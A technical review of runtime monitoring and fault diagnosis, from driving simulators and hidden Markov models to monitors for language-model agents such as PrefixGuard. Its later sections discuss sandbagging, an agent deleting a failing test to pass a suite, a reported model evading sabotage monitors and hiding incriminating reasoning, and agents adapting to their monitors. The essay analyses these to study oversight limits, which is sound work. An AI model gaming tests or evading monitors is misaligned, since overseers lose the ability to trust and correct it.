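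The paper also includes a corollary that bounds the chance of many mistakes on a single sample, but the corollary does not follow. Suppose a monitor makes ten mistakes on one sample in ten and none on the rest, so that it averages one mistake per sample. According to the corollary, with enough data the chance of at most two mistakes on a sample would be arbitrarily close to 1, but it is actually 90%. A bound on the average also weights all mistakes equally, so missing a pedestrian counts the same as wrongly flagging a truck as mislabelled.

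### Experiments in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator that records every obstacle's true position. The simulated car had a camera, lidar and radar. For each pair of obstacle lists, including the fused list, one test compared the number of obstacles in the shared field of view, a second checked whether matching obstacles were more than 2.5 metres apart, and a third compared the types of matching obstacles.

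The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys walking into the road. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 samples, about half of them with a failure. On the 165 test samples, the results were:

| Method | Correct status of individual failure modes | Correct on whether there is any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything that a failed test checks | 84.9% | 89.1% |
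| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best neural network for each task | 92.8% | 83.9% |

The factor graph is best at identifying which faults are present, but it is worse at detecting that a fault exists than a rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails, because it sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. Stacking two consecutive moments raises the detection accuracy of the smallest-explanation method to 93.3%.

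The figures in the first column overstate the monitors' performance, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time and a monitor is scored as correct for each inactive one it doesn't report. Antonante and colleagues also report that the factor graph found only 67% of the active failure modes, and that 85% of those it reported were active. The random split of the data may also inflate the results. Two samples taken 0.3 seconds apart on the same drive can end up on opposite sides of the split, so the test set resembles the training data more than a new road would. The bound on mistakes also requires independent samples, and these are not independent.

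In a separate scenario that was not part of the monitor's training, a deer crosses the road in front of the car. The radar detects it but the camera does not, so their lists of detected objects differ and the monitor raises an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car would need 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms.

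As the car gets closer, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. The lidar also misses it. The camera and lidar lists now agree, every test passes, and the alarm stops while the deer is still in the road. At least four failure modes are active, since both modules and both of their outputs are faulty, and the Weak-OR guarantee covers only three. The OR guarantee covers five, but it assumes that a test fails even when both lists are wrong, and here the test passes.

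### Learning from normal behaviour only

A failed comparison proves a fault only if the test never gives a false alarm. No amount of testing can establish this for a system that behaves at random, as with the rare false "b"s earlier. *Safe Partial Diagnosis from Normal Observations* (Stern and Juba, 2019) points out that a single observation can establish it for a deterministic system. If a healthy component always gives the same output for the same input, then seeing its output once shows what a healthy component must output whenever it gets that input again.

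The method records the inputs and outputs of every component while the system works properly, then compares each component with these records when the system malfunctions. A component is "surely faulty" if its current input is on record but its output has changed, and "normally behaving" if the output is the same. A "normally behaving" component could still have an intermittent fault, but assuming so would not help explain the malfunction. If the input is new, the method does not classify the component.

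The paper's example is a circuit in which components A and B receive the system's inputs and pass their outputs to C. In normal operation, with both inputs at 1, A, B and C all output 0. Later, with the same inputs, A and C output 1 while B still outputs 0. A is surely faulty and B is behaving normally. C has received a combination of inputs that is not on record, so the method cannot judge it, although a full model of the circuit would show that C is faulty too.

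The "surely" holds only if the component is deterministic when healthy, its output depends only on its current input, the monitor observes all of that input, and every component was healthy when the records were made. Stern and Juba note that if a healthy component can give different outputs for the same input, one can conclude only that it is faulty with high probability. Their extreme case is a component that should output random bits but always outputs 0, a fault that no single observation can reveal.

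They also estimate how many normal observations are enough. For n components with at most V possible inputs each, they give

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{nV}{\delta}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the records should then identify a faulty component in at least a fraction 1 − ε of abnormal cases. With ε = δ = 0.1, the formula gives 83 observations for 100 two-input logic gates and 106 for 1,000.

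The proof shows that the records probably contain every input whose probability is at least ε. It then treats the chance of meeting any unrecorded input as if it were the chance of meeting one particular unrecorded input. This does little harm for a gate with four possible inputs. But suppose that one of the 100 components has a thousand equally likely inputs. The formula gives 139 observations, which cover at most 139 of those inputs. If that component fails, its input will be on record less than 14% of the time, instead of the claimed 90%. The verdicts remain sound, but there are far fewer of them.

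The estimate also assumes that the system's inputs have the same distribution in abnormal cases as in normal ones. A fault that appears only on rare inputs breaks this assumption, because the records are unlikely to contain those inputs.

Monitors often cannot observe every connection inside a system. In that case, Stern and Juba apply the same comparison to groups of components whose inputs and at least one output are visible, and conclude that at least one component in the group is faulty. They tested this on a circuit with 65 components and 14 inputs, using 256 normal observations out of 16,384 possible input combinations. With all internal connections visible, the method found the faulty component in every trial. With eight visible, it found a group containing the faulty component in 55% of trials. With one visible, it did so in 30% of trials, and the group contained about twelve other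 components on average.

A car's camera module meets few of these conditions. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every input would be new. The method also detects only departures from a component's healthy behaviour. If a neural network fails to detect a deer, the method would miss the error, because the network would always have given the same output for that image.

### Learning a monitor and checking it against a model

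If there is a full probabilistic model of the system, a monitor can compute the risk while the system runs, as the monitor for the landing aeroplane does. A small device may lack the time or memory for this. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) gives a method that does the calculation beforehand and produces a finite automaton, which only has to look up its next state when an observation arrives.

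The method starts with a Markov model whose states the monitor cannot see. The risk of a sequence of observations is the probability that the system is now in a dangerous state, given that sequence. More generally, each state can have a number for how dangerous it is, and the risk is the expected value of that number. The user sets two thresholds. A sequence is unsafe if its risk is above the upper threshold and safe if its risk is below the lower one. Between the two, the monitor may either raise an alarm or not. The monitor is correct if, for every sequence up to a chosen length (the horizon), it raises an alarm when the sequence is unsafe and does not when it is safe. Failing to do the first is a missed alarm, and failing to do the second is a false alarm.

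In their example, a car starts on a dry road. It then moves to an icy patch with probability 0.9 or leaves the road with probability 0.1. From an icy patch, it returns to a dry stretch with probability 1/2, stays on ice with probability 1/4 and leaves the road with probability 1/4. Once off the road, it stays there. The sensor recognises a dry road but reports "icy" both on ice and off the road.

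After "dry, icy", the car is off the road with probability 0.1. After "dry, icy, icy", the car may still be on ice (0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225), may have just left the road (also 0.225), or may have left one step earlier (0.1). The risk is therefore (0.225 + 0.1)/0.55, or about 0.59. With both thresholds at 0.25 and a horizon of three observations, a monitor that raises an alarm after two consecutive "icy" readings is correct.

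To build such a monitor automatically, van der Maas and Junges use L*, a standard algorithm for learning automata. L* uses two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular sequence should raise an alarm, which a program answers by computing the risk. Once L* has enough answers to construct a candidate monitor, the second query is whether that monitor is correct. If it is not, the program returns a sequence that the candidate misclassifies, and learning continues.

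The second kind of question is hard because the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. The program turns it into a search over plans, each of which specifies an observation for every step. It runs the model under a plan and restarts whenever the model emits a different observation. Every run that reaches the end has therefore produced the planned sequence, so the share of these runs that end in danger equals the risk, which is 13/22 for "dry, icy, icy". A missed alarm exists if some plan leads to a risk above the threshold and the candidate raises no alarm.

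Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking a monitor is coNP-complete, so a method that is fast in all cases is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses models in which a sequence of observations assigns true or false to each variable of a logical formula. The risk reaches 1 only if the assignment makes the formula true, so finding the riskiest sequence would also solve Boolean satisfiability, a well-known hard problem.

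In practice the search can still cover many sequences. For an airport model with 128 states, the program took 21 minutes to show that a monitor with 394 states misses no alarm on any of about 10¹³ sequences. The largest checks covered about 10²² sequences. The horizon affects the running time more than the size of the model does. The icy-road model, which has three states, took less than a second to check with a horizon of 10 but 21 minutes with a horizon of 25.

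When van der Maas and Junges replaced the search of every sequence with a check of up to 100,000 randomly sampled ones, the learned monitors missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks. Sampling is likely to overlook rare misclassified sequences. A gap between the two thresholds allowed the learner to produce smaller monitors, with between a fifth and half as many states.

"Verified" here means that the monitor's alarms agree with the risk computed from the given model on every sequence the model can produce up to the horizon. A verified monitor can still miss a dangerous state or raise an alarm in a safe one. After "dry, icy", the verified monitor is silent, although one car in ten is already off the road. After "dry, icy, icy", it raises an alarm, although 41% of the cars are still on the road. Neither counts as an error, because verification compares the alarms with the computed risk, not with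 the car's actual state.

The check also does not show that the model is accurate. Suppose that a car on a dry stretch actually leaves the road at its next step with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The risk after "dry, icy" is then 0.3, which is above the threshold, but the verified monitor never raises an alarm after that sequence. The check does not cover longer sequences or sequences that the model rules out. During learning, the program labels the ruled-out sequences as safe, which van der Maas and Junges describe as an arbitrary choice. The monitor may therefore raise no alarm when a car produces one, even though the sequence shows that the model is wrong.

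### What a verdict is worth when an assumption is false

A monitor could instead report that its model no longer fits the system. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) uses four verdicts. The first three are that a requirement is satisfied, violated or still undecided, given an assumption about the system. The fourth, "out-of-model", means that no behaviour allowed by the assumption matches the observations.

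Their main example requires that event a occur within the first 10 time units and that event b not occur within the first 20. Suppose a is a successful self-test and b is a failure. Without an assumption, the monitor has to wait until time 20 has passed before it can report success, because a failure could still occur.

Now assume that no failure occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after a successful self-test. Suppose self-tests succeed at times 4 and 12, and no failure has occurred by time 12. The second self-test rules out a failure until time 22, so the monitor can report success at time 12, eight units earlier than before.

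The assumption also lets the monitor reach verdicts about failures it cannot observe. Suppose self-tests succeed at time 0, at some time between 6 and 7, and at some time between 15 and 16. The first rules out a failure until time 10, the second until at least 16, and the third until at least 25. These periods leave no gap, so by time 16 the monitor can report that the requirement is satisfied, even though it doesn't know exactly when two of the self-tests took place. Without the assumption, it could never report success.

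Cimatti and colleagues prove that a definite verdict stays valid as more observations arrive, but only if the assumption holds. If the monitor reports success at time 12 and an observable failure occurs at time 15, the requirement is violated. The observations then contradict the assumption, so the monitor switches to "out-of-model". Anyone who relied on the earlier verdict learns of the mistake three time units later.

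If failures are not observable, the monitor never corrects its error. Suppose the self-test is defective and a hidden failure occurs at time 12. The monitor receives the same three successful self-tests as before and reports at time 16 that there has been no failure. Its observations fit the assumption, so it never reports "out-of-model". An engineer would have to find the defect by other means, for example by deliberately causing a failure and checking whether the self-test still succeeds.

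## Which assumptions hold for AI agents

The guarantees in this theory rest on six assumptions. The engineer has a correct model of the system, a failure is an event in that model, and the monitor receives the signals listed in it. The probabilities stay fixed, the run lasts long enough, and the system does not adapt to the monitor. Our small example machines meet these assumptions because we defined them that way. For an AI agent, here a language model that carries out tasks through software tools, each assumption may be false.

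### A model of the agent

A language model is close to a Markov model because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends only on the text in its context window, so that text can serve as the state. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of a million tokens give about 10^(5,000,000) possible states. Those states also leave out the websites, databases and people that the agent deals with. An engineer who wants a model small enough to search has to learn one from records of what agents did.

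*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns such a model from about 62,000 recorded runs. (Xiaowei Huang, a co-author, also wrote the 2013 paper on diagnosability.) The runs come from four benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks: WebArena for web browsing, τ²-Bench for customer service, TerminalBench for command-line work, and SkillsBench for a mixture of tasks. Each run is labelled only by whether it succeeded.

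A fixed program turns every step of a run into a short record of the action, the tool, its arguments and its result. A small neural network then gives each record one of 16 event labels (32 for TerminalBench). A second network reads the labels in order and estimates the risk, the probability that the run will end in failure within the next H steps. The two networks learn together, so the labels group steps with similar implications for the risk, even if the actions differ.

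The automaton comes from the same labels. Huang and colleagues arrange all the label sequences in a tree, in which each node stands for one possible history. For each node they count the number n of times that this history occurs, and the share r of those occurrences that came within H steps of a failure. They merge nodes u and v if

$$|r_u - r_v| \leq 1.36\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_v}}\right)$$

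and if the nodes that follow them under the same labels also pass this test. With 100 occurrences each, two histories with failure rates of 10% and 35% are close enough to merge. With 10,000 each, the rates must be within three percentage points. The finished automata have between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and on H, and every state carries a risk estimated from a separate set of runs.

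The second network gives the warnings. To set its alarm threshold, Huang and colleagues take successful runs that played no part in training and choose a level that at most about 10% of them exceed. With H = 3, the results on new runs were:

| Benchmark | Failed runs with an alarm before the last step | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average share of a failed run still ahead at the alarm (0 if missed) |
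|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 9.0% | 5.9% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 9.5% | 22.4% |

The last column matters because it is easy to raise a correct alarm late in a run. A much simpler anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but with only 4% to 8% of the run left.

If future successful runs are statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs, the threshold guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most 10%, without needing a model of the agent. This limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can do worse, as happened on τ²-Bench. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, and it doesn't make alarms trustworthy where failures are rare. On τ²-Bench, where a third of the runs fail, about 80% of alarms are correct. If only one run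 in a hundred failed, about one alarm in 13 would be correct at the same error rates.

The automaton guarantees even less. A sound monitor has to wait for a state that only failed runs can reach, and this automaton has none. Huang and colleagues compute the risk of a state as

$$\frac{c + 5\bar p}{N + 5},$$

where N is the number of visits to the state in the calibration runs, c is the number of those visits that came shortly before a failure, and p̄ is the overall share of such moments. The result is below 1 even if c equals N. That is the right choice, because twenty failures in twenty visits do not show that a healthy run could never get there. For the same reason, an event that never followed a certain state in training leads to a default state. The automaton treats it as unfamiliar, not as impossible.

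Learning also makes the model less precise. Merging joins pieces of different runs into paths that no agent took, so Huang and colleagues check every rule violation they find in the automaton against the original record. One label can also cover quite different actions, as in the τ²-Bench automaton, where rebooting a customer's phone and testing whether it can send picture messages count as the same event.

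The automata are fairly accurate on tasks that occurred in their training runs. For six simple rules about the order of events, the predicted share of runs that break each rule came within 1.1 percentage points of the share in new runs of those tasks. Huang and colleagues note that nobody has measured the method on unseen tasks or agents. When used as monitors on WebArena with a 10% limit on false alarms, the automata never raised an alarm. An alarm in the riskiest state alone would have flagged at least 15 of the 136 successful calibration runs, and the limit allowed only 12.

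### What counts as a failure

The theory treats a failure as an event f at a definite step, but these benchmarks label whole runs as failures. Two runs can share their first ten steps and end differently, so an alarm may come before anything has gone wrong. PrefixGuard therefore predicts failures more than it diagnoses them, but its predictions lack the certainty that Bertrand and colleagues require.

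The verdicts can be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, because an earlier audit had found errors such as incorrect answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A monitor trained on labels from a faulty answer key learns to detect disagreement with that key.

Written rules are more exact. Huang and colleagues wrote five for the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, including one that requires refunds to go to the original payment method or the owner's gift card. They checked 359 runs against these rules. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule. Of the 94 failures, 19 broke at least one rule and 75 broke none.

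In one task, a customer wants to return two items and exchange a pair of boots from the same order, and prefers the exchange if the shop can't do both. One agent files the return first. This changes the order's status, so the shop's software rejects the exchange. Another agent makes the exchange first, and the software rejects the return. Both agents break the rule against acting on an order whose status no longer permits it, but only the first fails the task. Whether the monitor should have raised an alarm on the second run depends on how its designer defined failure.

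A rule about tool calls gives the theory a definite event, but that event appears directly in the log, so the monitor has nothing to infer. Hidden failures are harder to define. An agent sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability in a test. This is a failure by comparison with what the agent could have done, so its log may contain no step that an engineer could label f.

### What the monitor receives

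An agent's own behaviour determines much of the evidence about it. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, measured this on an agent that sets prices for a simulated hotel. The agent uses what is in effect a large table, rather than a language model, to look up the price for each combination of time, unsold rooms and market conditions.

Zhu and Chang divided the table into 24 components and simulated each at three levels of demand, giving 72 units. To plant a fault, they moved the prices in some of a component's cells up or down by one step. For each unit, the monitor receives only two summary figures, not individual decisions. These figures measure how far the current behaviour is from that of a healthy agent. If the agent rarely enters the changed cells, both figures stay almost the same, and no method of analysis can recover the fault from them.

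A unit must therefore pass two checks before the monitor interprets it. First, the healthy agent must have visited the component often enough in at least 14 of 15 batches of simulated runs. Second, the healthy and current runs must both have visited it often enough in the same batches. Of the 72 units, 55 passed the first check, and 54 of those passed the second. The monitor abstains on the other 18, which means only that it has too little evidence.

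Among the admitted units, detection depended on the affected traffic, which is the share of the healthy agent's visits that fall in the changed cells:

| Intended affected traffic | Detected, changed cells chosen at random | Detected, busy cells favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| 30% | 17 of 54 | 13 of 54 |
| 50% | 37 of 54 | 35 of 54 |
| 75% | 52 of 54 | 49 of 54 |
| 95% | 54 of 54 | 54 of 54 |

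The amount of traffic a fault affected predicted detection better than the share of cells it changed, with 29% lower prediction error. A fault in a few cells is easy to find if they get a lot of traffic, but even a fault in many cells can be almost undetectable when those cells get little.

The monitor must also avoid false alarms on healthy agents. When Zhu and Chang compared healthy runs with other healthy runs, none of the 20 components that passed both checks set off a false alarm. With so few components, this shows only that the false-alarm rate is below 13.9%, at 95% confidence. The results also come from one simulator and one kind of fault. Zhu and Chang describe their checks as a procedure for finite samples and don't claim a general theorem about diagnosability.

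The pricing agent resembles the scheduler that always takes the safe option, but its fault is hidden unintentionally, because its policy rarely leads it to the faulty cells. For the same reason, the fault does little harm for now. But when demand rises, rooms sell faster and the agent moves into the cells for low stock, so a fault that was undetectable last month can start to lose money in the same week it becomes detectable.

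For language-model agents, even a complete log may not show what went wrong. Huang and colleagues had AI reviewers examine 500 failed runs, and the reviewers could see each action and its result. In 147 of the runs, they found too little evidence to identify any problem.

### Written reasoning and internal activations

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Like any additional signal, this text never enlarges a monitor's belief set, and it can show whether a run failed when the tool calls alone do not. Suppose an agent has deleted a failing test, and the log shows only that all tests pass. If the agent also wrote "delete the test so the suite passes", a monitor that reads this can detect why they pass. But the chain of thought helps only to the extent that it differs between failed and healthy runs.

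This difference has become smaller in at least one leading model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text and concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

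Most of OpenAI's findings about evasion come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also describes tests in which OpenAI did not change the signals that reach the monitor, and reports a decrease in monitorability on its standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* also quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. The decline was not a complete surprise, since several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of monitoring.

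Less informative reasoning also makes other safety figures harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the flags relied partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour rather than from Astra misbehaving less. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using work by Astra, inside the company and for customers, but its overview gives no false-alarm rate for these monitors.

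Access to text is not enough if the reader cannot interpret it. Huang and colleagues gave another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the record of a run so far and asked how likely it was to fail within three steps. On SkillsBench its answers scored 0.08 for average precision, a measure on which random guesses would score about 0.09 and perfect ones 1. Their own monitor scored 0.59. (The test used only 200 samples per benchmark, and the model had no training for this task.)

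A monitor can also read the model's internal activations. The model computes its text from them, so in principle they contain at least as much information as the text. To use them, engineers usually train a probe, a small classifier that learns to tell activations in failed runs from those in healthy ones. In the theory, the probe's output is one more observable symbol.

Suppose a probe fires at 20% of steps after a failure and at 1% of steps in healthy runs. Each firing multiplies the odds of failure by 20, and a monitor would need about 16 to 23 steps on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Healthy runs can also set off the probe, so it cannot provide the certainty that A-diagnosability requires, but it can support AA-diagnosability.

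Even this calculation assumes that the probe's errors at different steps are independent. An agent that works on one task for an hour has similar activations throughout, so whatever causes one error may cause others. Three false firings would multiply the odds by 8,000, even though they may all be the same mistake repeated. The error rate per step therefore doesn't determine how often a healthy run sets off the alarm, so an engineer has to measure that on whole runs.

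Changes in model design may make text less useful to monitors. Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computing before it writes anything. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody can follow a model's reasoning. A monitor would then depend on activations for evidence it now gets from text.

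### Fixed probabilities and long runs

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on 15 models. Where the provider allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens, to zero. Many agents still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to causes such as rounding errors and how many other requests the provider's computers are handling.

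A Markov model allows random behaviour, but its probabilities must depend only on the current state. For AI agents, they also depend on how busy a data centre is and, for many agents, on how the user words the request. Event rates measured on one set of instructions may not apply to a paraphrase.

Wrong rates change only the detection delay for A-diagnosability in a finite model, but they can make a monitor that adds up likelihood ratios unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues also found that repeated runs are more alike in the kinds of action they contain than in the order of those actions. A monitor that relies on a particular order of events therefore has less regularity to use than one that counts them.

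A guarantee of detection with probability one also assumes that the run lasts until the evidence appears. The average run in PrefixGuard's data has 9 steps on WebArena, 16 on τ²-Bench, 32 on SkillsBench and 37 on TerminalBench. If a failure is equally likely at every step and, as in the running example, has a 10% chance of showing at each later step, a monitor will catch about 32% of failures in a 9-step run and 74% in a 37-step run.

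Short runs are less of an obstacle if the failure is a lasting property of the model, such as a tendency to tamper with tests, because the monitor can combine evidence from thousands of runs. If the failure is a single unauthorised action, the monitor has only the evidence from that one short run.

The last assumption may not hold if an agent can tell what its monitor records and changes its behaviour accordingly. A guarantee then has to cover every scheduler, not just the behaviour that engineers measured.

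### What testing can establish

Without a trustworthy model, an engineer can still test the monitor by causing failures and counting how many it detects. If the monitor misses a fraction m of failures, the chance that it detects n independent ones in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 0.001, this falls just below 5% at n = 2,995. So after 2,995 detections without a miss, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1%.

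| Detections without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| about 3 million | 0.0001% |

No number of tests brings the bound to zero, so testing cannot establish detection with probability one. If one failure in 10,000 leaves no trace, the monitor has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 tests.

The first row is the bound from the hotel study, with false alarms in place of misses. The study's healthy comparisons also show that the bound depends heavily on what counts as one test. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, report the same result for the 54 admitted units, which would give a bound of 5.4%. But these units are the same 20 components at different levels of demand, and a component that behaves well at one level will probably behave well at another. Zhu and Chang therefore base their claim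 on the 20 components, not on the units or the millions of simulated runs behind them. Similarly, 2,995 tests that are all variations on twenty ways of stealing a password give much less information than the 2,995 independent tests the formula assumes.

The bound also applies only to failures like those in the tests. An engineer can make an agent open a forbidden file on command and count the alarms, but this does not show whether an agent that opened the file on its own initiative would leave the same traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a related point about the company's own evaluations, warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

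### For and against model-based guarantees

Huang and colleagues argue for models mainly by demonstrating one. They combine the learned automaton with a small automaton for each retail rule and search every reachable combination, at most 364 for any rule. This search led them to rule violations that the benchmark's verdicts had missed. Adding a rule can also supply memory that the learned model lacks. One state in their automaton had an estimated failure risk of 14%. When they added a rule that the agent must look something up between any two changes, this state split into three cases with risks of 10%, 16% and 31%.

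The boots example also suggests that an engineer can have a correct model of part of an agent's surroundings, even if nobody has a correct model of the agent. An order's status changes only in the ways that the shop's programmers wrote into the software.

Zhu and Chang also began in favour of exact methods but became more sceptical. They had planned to show that an exact algorithm, which provably finds the lowest-weight set of faulty components that explains all the evidence, locates faults better than a quick approximate one. The two algorithms gave identical answers in all 12 trials. An audit traced this to how the evidence had been prepared. Each of the most informative tests altered a single component and then checked that same component, so the result already identified the fault and neither algorithm had anything to work out. They call the exact guarantee "real but conditional". It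 applied to the evidence as their software had encoded it, and the proof did not show that the encoding had made the problem trivial.

Rabanser and colleagues want AI developers to learn from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers explicitly model possible failures, but for agents they propose measurement. They say a deployed agent's surroundings keep changing as companies move databases and update tools, so they recommend repeated tests under varied conditions, continued after release. A failure model that was correct in spring may describe tools that no longer exist by autumn. OpenAI regards alignment, meaning training the model to behave as intended, as the primary protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

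The "out-of-model" verdict of Cimatti and colleagues partly answers the objection about changing tools. It lets a monitor report that its assumptions no longer hold, provided that the change is visible to it. The objection about encoding is harder to answer, because a proof cannot establish that its own premises are true. Most failures may also occur outside the part of the world that engineers can model exactly. In the retail data, four out of five failed runs broke none of the five rules.

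The table sets each assumption beside the guarantees that need it and the evidence from AI agents.

| Assumption | Guarantees that need it | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the agent is correct | All. L and A need the list of possible events; P and AA also need the rates. | Learned automata predict average behaviour well on familiar tasks but cannot rule any event out. |
| A failure is an event at a definite step | All | True of rules about tool calls, which the log shows directly. Benchmark verdicts judge whole runs and are sometimes wrong. Sandbagging may have no such step. |
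| The monitor receives the signals that the model lists | All | In the hotel study, 18 of 72 units produced too little evidence to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. |
| Probabilities stay fixed | P and AA. A needs only that the chance of detection does not shrink towards zero. | Results vary between identical runs, and for many models with the wording of the task. |
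| The run is long enough | All. L needs a known number of steps; the others may need any number. | Average runs have 9 to 37 steps on four benchmarks. |
| The agent does not adapt to the monitor | Any guarantee that rests on measured behaviour and does not cover every scheduler | When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. |
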